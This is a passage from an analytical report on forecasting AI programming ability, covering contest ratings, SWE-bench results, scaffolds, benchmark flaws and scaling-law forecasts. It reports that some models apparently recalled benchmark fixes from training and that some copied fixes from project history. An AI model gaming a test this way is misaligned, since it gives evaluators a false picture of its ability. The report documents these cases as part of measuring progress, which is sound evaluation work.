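Time limits affect people more than models. A candidate in an interview has perhaps half an hour for a question, while a model writes its answer in a minute or so. Students often spend several days on one project in the third course in Savelka and colleagues' study. Comparing only the finished answers leaves out the model's speed, which would be valuable at work. In a contest, though, speed doesn't help much if the model can't solve the problem.

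### From the bottom 5% to first place

The contest results then changed faster than any of these studies had suggested. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings for the company's later models on contests from December 2023 and 2024, all held after the models' training data ended. The table adds the two earlier ratings, which OpenAI calculated separately.

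| Model | Released or announced | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 260 | below 5th |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 | below 5th |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1673 | 89th |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The percentiles depend on which users OpenAI counted. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 put it above 72% of recently active users, yet OpenAI places o1-preview, which has a slightly higher rating, at only the 62nd percentile.

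A forecaster in March 2023 had two ratings to work with, 260 and 392. The models were released three and a half months apart, so the rating rose by about 39 points a month. A straight line through the two ratings gives roughly 930 for May 2024, fairly close to GPT-4o's actual rating of 808. For December 2024 it gives about 1,200, less than half of o3's rating.

The ratings from GPT-3 to GPT-4 gave no sign of this. GPT-3 had no rating, and the two models that did were so close to the bottom of the scale that half their simulations ended at zero. The sharp change came with the reasoning models, and o1 and o3 could also run code while they worked. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of the fast one. Zhang and colleagues had found this kind of self-checking missing in 2023.

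Scores also rose in international contests, under stricter conditions. In 2024 OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training on programming in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for school students. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours to solve six problems, with up to 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, at the 49th percentile. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the same system scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 within the 50-submission limit.

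At the September 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of them, enough for second place. The ten included one that no human team solved, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts as quickly as possible. The organisers confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

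OpenAI's entry solved all twelve problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that GPT-5 solved eleven and an experimental model solved the last and hardest. He added that the models could run code but had no internet access. AiNews reported that the best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved eleven.

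Soon the best results no longer required a proprietary model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Like AlphaCode, their system generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and chose which to submit.

In August 2026 an Nvidia system beat every human contestant at the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The gold threshold was 361.12. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms that Xu Qiwen of China came first among nearly 400 human participants, with 498.27.

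Computing power makes a large difference, though Ginsburg does not list it among the limits. On the 2025 problems, further training raised a much smaller Nvidia model's score from 130 points to 291. Repeatedly generating, testing and refining solutions during the contest then raised it to 468, a slightly larger gain than the one from training.

### What passing an exam shows about a model

A job interview tests a tiny part of the job, but employers rely on it because the relevant abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can devise an algorithm under pressure has almost certainly also learned to read an error message, move a file and notice when a line of code is disabled, so the interviewer doesn't need to test those skills. A language model learns very differently, from text, and might have the tested ability without the others. If so, passing is much weaker evidence that a model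 can do the job than that a person can, even when the questions haven't leaked.

In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 solved two of three Codewars problems at 4 kyu on the first attempt but failed a simple memory-management exercise at 7 kyu, near the bottom of the difficulty scale, despite repeated corrections from the researchers. That record would be unusual for a person. In the third course that Savelka and colleagues tested the same year, GPT-4 answered all ten questions on the software development test correctly. It had more trouble with the project on the same subject than with any other project, earning 14 of 95 points at first and 42 after 34 rounds of feedback. The project covered debugging, testing and restructuring code.

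That last result is partly unfair to the model. It had no way to move files or use the command line, so the researchers skipped two tasks worth 24 points, and it couldn't see the full test reports that students get. It earned 42 of the 71 points on the tasks it attempted. But some of the failures had little to do with tools. GPT-4 could not fix a line that was 81 characters long when the limit was 79. In a multiple-choice question, it predicted a program's output as though the final line would run, even though that line was commented out.

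Defenders of contests can reasonably reply that organisers write new problems for every contest, so a model can't just recall the answers, and that the hidden tests are thorough. By comparison, Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of contest problems, at least 30% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. Unlike HumanEval, contests also place models and people on the same scale, which was wide enough to record a rise from 392 to 2724.

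There is some evidence that skill in contests carries over to project work. OpenAI also tested its models on 65 tasks from HackerRank, a company that runs programming tests for employers. The tasks involve building features in small projects with several files. o1 completed 64% on the first attempt, about 13 percentage points more than GPT-4o. On Codeforces, GPT-4o placed in the 11th percentile and o1 in the 89th. The two scales aren't equivalent, but anyone judging progress on project work by the contest results would have expected a much larger gain.

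All of this evidence bears on reading (a), how well models do on set problems. By that standard, models are well past the forecast target. At the end of 2024, o1 outranked nearly nine in ten Codeforces competitors, and few mid-level programmers would do as well. Contests provide almost no information about readings (b) and (c), the length of task a model can finish and whether maintainers accept its changes. Contest problems take a person a few hours at most and come with complete instructions, and nobody has to maintain the winning program afterwards.

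## Repairing real software, and what tools and reasoning added

Much of a programmer's job is changing an existing codebase, which contest problems don't involve. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of work with 2,294 bug fixes and small additions from 12 popular Python projects. GPT-4 solved almost none of them, though it had solved two thirds of HumanEval.

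### How SWE-bench works

The tasks come from GitHub, where users describe bugs and feature requests in issues. Someone then submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change, and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing.

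A model attempts a task in four steps:

1. It receives the text of the issue and the repository, the project's complete code, as it stood before the fix.
2. It writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.
3. The testing software applies the patch and runs the project's own tests, which the model has not seen.
4. The task counts as solved if the tests that the human fix repaired now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

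Typically, one test checks the repair and 51 check that nothing else has broken. The codebases average 438,000 lines, but the median human fix changes about 15 lines in a single function. The hard part is finding the right place and making a change that fits the surrounding code.

One task comes from Sphinx, a documentation generator. The issue reported that a section headed "Other Parameters" ignored a formatting option. SWE-Llama, an open model that Jimenez and colleagues had tuned for such tasks, found the right function but rewrote it as though the option were always on. The rewrite failed one of the project's tests, which turned the option off. The human fix checked the setting first, as a similar function in the same file already did.

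### GPT-4's first scores

The version of GPT-4 that Jimenez and colleagues tested could take in 32,768 tokens at a time, far less than a whole codebase. So they used BM25, a search formula that ranks files by the words they share with the issue, and gave the model the top results. For almost half the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed changing. In a second set-up, GPT-4 received exactly the files the human fix changed. In a third, it received only the changed parts of those files, with 15 lines on either side.

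| What GPT-4 received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Files found by the search | 0% |
| The files that the human fix changed | 1.74% |
| Only the parts around the fix | 3.4% |

The first two results cover a random quarter of the tasks (574) because of the cost. Other models did little better. With the search, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% and GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, solved 1.31%.

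Compared with GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval, these scores were the clearest sign in 2023 that scores on short problems overstated how well a model could do the job. Trouble finding the right file explains at most part of the gap, since GPT-4 solved only about one task in thirty even when it was shown almost exactly where the change belonged.

But some of the failures had little to do with programming. GPT-4 wrote 573 patches from the files the search found, and the testing software could apply only 85 of them, even after trying to correct their format automatically. A human programmer edits the file and lets a tool produce the patch. Having the model rewrite whole files did not solve the problem, and it lowered Claude 2's score from 4.8% to 2.2% when Claude 2 had the right files.

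### Removing the impossible tasks

SWE-bench also contained tasks that hardly anyone could have solved from the description. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether they were missing something. To pass the hidden test, a solution had to display a warning worded exactly like the one in the original fix. The maintainers had settled on that wording in a discussion that the model wasn't given.

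OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to fail a correct solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the remainder, OpenAI built a 500-task set called SWE-bench Verified, including as many tasks as possible that would take a developer over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

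The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Most are therefore small repairs like those a mid-level programmer routinely makes. There is no measured human score, but OpenAI expects a typical engineer to solve less than 100% of the tasks.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, both with a scaffold called Agentless. Verified has fewer long tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as expected if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible. GPT-4's first scores were probably too low for the same reason, though they would still be below 7% if doubled.

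### The same model with better tools

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, the software around it. At each turn, GPT-4 Turbo writes a short thought and one command. The commands let it search the repository, view a file 100 lines at a time, replace a range of lines and run programs. If an edit contains a syntax error, the scaffold discards it and shows the model what went wrong.

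The model usually starts by writing a small program to reproduce the bug, or by searching for the code responsible. It then alternates between editing and running the code. This is much closer to how a programmer works than writing a patch in one pass.

Yang and colleagues tested several set-ups on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes that are more self-contained, and some on the full benchmark. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's 2024 comparison of scaffolds.

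| GPT-4 with | Full SWE-bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, one pass | 1.31% | 2.67% |
| A command line only | not tested | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.0% |
| CodeR, a later scaffold | not given | 28.3% |

GPT-4's score on Lite thus rose about tenfold without a new generation of model. Access to a plain command line alone raised it fourfold. Each solved task on Lite cost $1.67 in computing with SWE-agent, compared with $0.13 in a single pass.

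Small details of the scaffold greatly affected performance. Without the editing command, SWE-agent's score on Lite fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%, and removing the syntax check lowered it to 15.0%. With a search tool that displayed one result at a time, SWE-agent scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool, because the model tended to look through every result and use up its budget.

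The syntax check helped because GPT-4 Turbo often had trouble recovering from its own mistakes. About half of its runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. An attempt at an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a first failure. Better tools could not fix everything. In 52% of the unsolved tasks on Lite, the fix was wrong or too narrow, according to an automatic classification that agreed with the researchers' labels 87% of the time.

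A SWE-bench score depends on the scaffold as well as the model, and changing the scaffold could even reverse the ranking of two models. On the full benchmark, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo by 3.79% to 1.31% with retrieved files, but lost by 10.46% to 12.47% in SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed with GPT-4 Turbo.

By 2026 elaborate scaffolds had lost much of their advantage. The testing company Vals AI gives most models only a command line. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% this way and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own agent. Claude Opus 4.8 also does slightly better with the command line than in Anthropic's Claude Code. Newer models seem to have learned to do for themselves much of what SWE-agent did for GPT-4 Turbo. A poor set-up can still hold a model back, though. The research group Epoch AI reports in its *SWE-bench Verified* that models' scores rose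 significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

Reasoning models raised scores in another way, through reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model writes a long chain of reasoning followed by a program, which software tests. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct programs more likely. Programming suits this method because tests can judge millions of attempts without a person reading them. OpenAI found that o1 learned in this way to correct its errors, break hard problems into parts, and try a new approach when the current one failed.

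The second change is how much computation the model uses to answer. OpenAI reports that performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer, and illustrates this with results on contest mathematics.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* separates the effects of training and scaffolding more clearly than most comparisons do. Further reinforcement learning on programming raised o1's Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807. Discarding solutions that failed the example tests raised it to 2092, and a full hand-designed procedure for choosing among many solutions raised it to 2214. Selection therefore added about three times as many points to o1's rating as the extra training did. o3 reached 2724 through more reinforcement learning, with no hand-designed selection.

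On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI measured gains of 8.1 percentage points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, 8.6 from o1-preview to o1, and 22.8 from o1 to o3. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so the model had to rely on Agentless. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of better tool use.

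Results from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that reasoning alone had a more modest effect on repair work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company's general-purpose model, V3, solved 42.0% of Verified, while its reasoning model, R1, solved 49.2%. R1 also outperformed 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 50.8% on Verified, slightly above both R1 and o1. Long reasoning clearly helped in contests, but in early 2025 it was only one of several ways to improve software repair.

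Reinforcement learning on tested programs and computation per answer barely varied from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so even a well-fitted curve through those models' results could not show what would happen when developers increased both.

### From 33% to 97%

The best published scores on SWE-bench Verified rose as follows:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o in Agentless | 33.2% |
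| December 2024, before o3 | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55.0% |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 71.7% |
| August 2025 | best score at the time | 74.9% |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

The two December 2024 scores come from Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey. The survey's median respondent expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the score reached was 80.9%, which Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5* attributes to that model. The systems ran in different scaffolds, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, Vals AI measured only 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its plain command line, the same set-up in which Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%.

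Vals AI also breaks its results down by how long the tasks would take a developer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% of those under 15 minutes but only 40% of those between one and four hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 98% and 90%. Anyone who defines mid-level work as well-described repairs of up to an hour or so would conclude that models had mastered it by September 2026. However, maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

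### Why OpenAI abandoned the test

In February 2026, when the best score was still 80.9%, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. Its reasons, given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), were that many tests were faulty and that models had seen some of the tasks and answers in training.

OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In a task from the algebra program SymPy, the tests cover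 three separate bugs, only one of which is in the description.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix, including the exact condition it added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers while it asked the questions, but OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

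There was much less sign of this in 2023. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, although the older code had been public for longer.

The 2026 scores are hard to explain without some inside knowledge. OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If these were impossible to solve from their descriptions, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements from each project's conventions, or the audit may have been too strict.

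OpenAI's evidence suggests that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, relied on memory. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

Epoch AI's independent review had been more optimistic about the tests. It estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged every original fix and three developers had checked every task. Even by that estimate, an uninformed solver could score at most 90% to 95%, less than Claude Opus 5 did. Not all of the rise from 80.9% to 97.0% should be counted as progress in programming, but the benchmark can't show how much should.

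OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task whose instructions call for a single space while the hidden test expects two. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied the fix from the project's history.

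### What a forecaster could have known in March 2023

SWE-bench did not exist in March 2023, so a forecaster had no record of models repairing real software. Having the scores earlier would have helped little. On the 574 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues used for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 solved 4 and GPT-4 solved 10 when both were given the right files. Measured between the models' original releases, which were three and a half months apart, the score rose by 0.30 percentage points a month. At that constant rate, it would reach 50% in September 2036.

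A line in log-odds gives a completely different answer:

- GPT-3.5: ln(4 / 570) = −4.96
- GPT-4: ln(10 / 564) = −4.03
- Target of 50%: ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

The log-odds rose by 0.93 in three and a half months. At that rate, the remaining 4.03 would take about 15 months, until June 2024. If GPT-3.5 had solved six tasks instead of four, the forecast would have been a year later, in June 2025. The forecast is this sensitive because the scores are so close to zero, and for the same reason the choice of line changes it by twelve years.

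The log-odds date looks good in hindsight, since Amazon's agent had reached 55.0% on the easier Verified set by December 2024. That was partly luck, because the extrapolation assumes models that answer in one pass from files someone else has chosen, not agents.

A careful forecaster could have foreseen some of this. HumanEval didn't require searching a codebase, and Codex was already known to do worse on instructions with more steps, so there was good reason to think GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval overstated its competence at the job. There was also evidence that GPT-4 could do more than its single-pass scores suggested. Repeated attempts had more than doubled Codex's HumanEval score, and CodeT had added almost 18 points to GPT-3.5's. These considerations push a forecast in opposite directions, and a forecaster could not tell from the scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4 which would matter more.

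## Predicting code scores from training compute and from other tests

A trend line through past scores predicts future scores from dates alone. Forecasters have also tried to predict a model's score from its training compute or its results on other benchmarks. OpenAI closely predicted part of GPT-4's HumanEval result from compute while the model was still in training. Forecasters outside the company found later models harder to predict, partly because they lacked the figures OpenAI had.

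### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

A company usually trains its largest model only once because of the cost, so it wants to know beforehand how good the model will be. To predict this, it can train several much smaller models, measure their error, and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its training compute, size or data.

The usual measure of error is the loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and one of 5% gives 3.00. The model's loss is the average over many tokens.

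OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's loss, using the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute and a, b and c are fitted constants. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, while c is the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

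Loss doesn't show how many programming problems a model can solve, so OpenAI also predicted pass rates on HumanEval. It did this in four steps:

1. It measured how often each small model solved each problem.
2. It set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, judging difficulty by the small models' results.
3. It fitted the formula −E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k) to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. E is the average over the problems in a group, and α and k are positive constants.
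4. It extended the curve to GPT-4's compute and recorded the prediction before training finished.

As an invented example, suppose the left side of the formula is 3.0 for a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and falls by a fifth each time compute grows tenfold. Three tenfold steps reach GPT-4's compute and bring the value to 3.0 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1.54. If every problem in the group had the same pass rate, that rate would have risen from 5% to 21%.

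OpenAI published a graph for the third-easiest group of problems, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

OpenAI didn't explain the miss. One possible reason is that the formula, unlike the one for loss, has no constant c, so it implies that every pass rate will reach 100% with enough compute. Some HumanEval problems have vague descriptions or faulty reference solutions, and a good model can keep failing those. The effect would be most visible among easy problems, where few other failures remain.

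### Why OpenAI averaged logarithms

The average pass rate hides most of a model's progress on hard problems. Suppose a group contains one easy problem and one hard one. A small model solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. A larger model still solves the easy one 90% of the time but solves the hard one 10% of the time.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 90% | 90% |
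| Hard problem | 1% | 10% |
| Average pass rate | 45.5% | 50% |
| Average of −ln(pass rate) | 2.36 | 1.20 |

The larger model is ten times as likely to solve the hard problem. The average score rises by only 4.5 points, but the logarithmic measure falls by almost half. A rise from 0.1% to 1% changes the logarithmic measure as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so it can show progress long before the average score moves.

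OpenAI left out the hardest problems because a model that never solves a problem has a measured pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm. Even a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, the number Chen and colleagues used for Codex. The hardest problems are also the ones where forecasters would most like to know when a model will start to succeed. OpenAI expected the formula to hold for them too, but couldn't test that.

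The logarithmic measure also doesn't determine the ordinary score. For two problems, a value of 1.20 could mean pass rates of 90% and 10%, which average 50%, or pass rates of 30% on both. To predict the ordinary score, forecasters need to know how pass rates vary across the problems. Grouping the problems by difficulty helps, because problems in the same group should have similar rates.

OpenAI's prediction extended a curve across a thousandfold increase in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a similar method by fitting a curve to models trained with less compute and checking its forecast against the actual result for the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful only when the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. That test used other models and another benchmark, so it doesn't contradict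 OpenAI's result, but it does suggest that a thousandfold forecast won't always work so well.

### Why ability on long tasks can seem to appear suddenly

OpenAI's success seemed to conflict with a finding from the year before. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

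Arithmetic was one example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero at adding three-digit numbers. Adding four- or five-digit numbers required the full 175 billion parameters.

Flat scores also proved misleading on Word in Context, a test in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at full size. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a design similar to GPT-3's and about eight times as much training compute.

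If programming ability emerged in this way, a forecaster could learn little from GPT-4's near-zero score on SWE-bench, because the next model might solve almost none of the problems or almost all of them.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the tasks. Many of the tests gave credit only if a whole answer was right. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is

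p^L

The same formula applies to a programming task with many steps, all of which have to succeed:

| Success on each step | Task with 5 steps | Task with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

A seemingly modest improvement in per-step success, from 95% to 99%, raises a model's success on the 50-step task from 8% to 61% but adds only 18 points on the 5-step task. The same improvement can therefore look like a sudden new ability or a benchmark close to saturation, depending on whether only long or only short tasks are tested.

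Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would solve about one 50-step task in 200. A tester with 20 such tasks would probably see it solve none and might conclude that it lacked the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sudden jump became a steady improvement when they counted wrong digits instead of marking each answer right or wrong. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported.

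### What the scoring argument leaves open

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They accepted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, and found that the loss on six of their tasks improved even while the scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that sudden gains also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer, and that the improving loss didn't help them predict the scale at which the score would jump.

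Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice questions are still marked right or wrong. The jumps in one family of Google models disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the correct answer. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two other multiple-choice tests still rose sharply once a model's loss passed a certain threshold, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the right answer. Strict scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

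There is little direct evidence for software. In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) tested four sizes of the open model CodeGen, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, translating code between programming languages, and writing short messages that describe code changes. They fitted a straight line to the scores and counted an ability as emergent only if the scores were far enough from the line. They found no emergence in any task.

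This is weak evidence against sudden gains. In the bug-fixing example described in detail, the three smaller models solved none of 100 cases and the largest solved one, so there was hardly any ability to study. The test also had a high threshold, counting a gain as sudden only if the average distance from the line was more than 10 percentage points. With these four model sizes, a jump from zero to 60% at the largest size would still have counted as gradual.

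Being able to predict when a jump will come matters more to a forecaster than knowing whether the jump is real. The formula p^L helps only if the forecaster knows the success rate per step (p) and the number of steps (L), and real programming work doesn't divide neatly into steps. The steps also aren't independent, because a programmer who makes a mistake can notice it and go back. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent either.

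Agents can also catch and fix their own mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of steps and a tool lets it fix half of its mistakes. Its success rate per step rises to 97.5%, and its success rate on a 50-step task rises from 8% to 28%, with no change to the model. This may be one reason better scaffolds raised GPT-4's SWE-bench scores so much, and a scaling law fitted to single-pass models would not account for it.

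### Predicting one benchmark from others

Few people outside the large companies can train a series of models for a forecast. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 existing public models. One curve of score against compute doesn't fit all these models, because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute.

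Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so the researchers used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Within one developer's family of models, these combined scores rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. The researchers then used an S-shaped curve to relate the combined scores to results on a new benchmark.

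This method predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from the results of weaker models. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on ordinary tests. The method doesn't require knowing a new model's compute if its scores on ordinary tests are available. But for a model that doesn't exist yet, those scores must be predicted first.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores by using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. With the method they chose, they first extended the trend in models' Elo ratings, which are like chess ratings but based on people's comparisons of two models' answers. They then estimated what benchmark score a model with a given rating would get.

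"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and agents with simple, general-purpose scaffolds would solve 54%. The paper warned that both figures might be too low, because its method didn't account for models that spend more computation on each answer.

The best published score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. The best score was 97.0% by September 2026, so it reached the forecast level less than nine months late. An S-shaped curve that ends at 100% also doesn't account for faulty tasks, and the forecast was above the 83.6% ceiling that OpenAI's later audit implied.

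The forecast for simple agents was off by much more, and in the other direction. Vals AI measured 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with only a command line, 22 points above the forecast. The two set-ups aren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, but it had almost closed by the forecast date.

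Their warning was therefore correct for simple agents but not for the best ones. The relationship between ratings and scores had depended on how much the scaffold contributed, and that contribution changed during the year.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is useful for only a short part of a long trend, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula

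score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly the score rises. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 100%, and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. The zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 4, the formula gives scores of 17% for GPT-4, 75% for o1 and 93% for GPT-5. The gains shrink as scores approach 100%, even if capability keeps rising, just as they do when log-odds follow a straight line.

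The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues extended this trend three years ahead and forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. That would exceed GPT-5's capability by roughly three times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They call the forecast naive because it assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate.

Ho and colleagues checked their method and found that a forecast made with it in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year. Reasoning models arrived at that point and set every new record afterwards. When the researchers allowed the line to bend, it bent in April 2024, and its slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method with different units.

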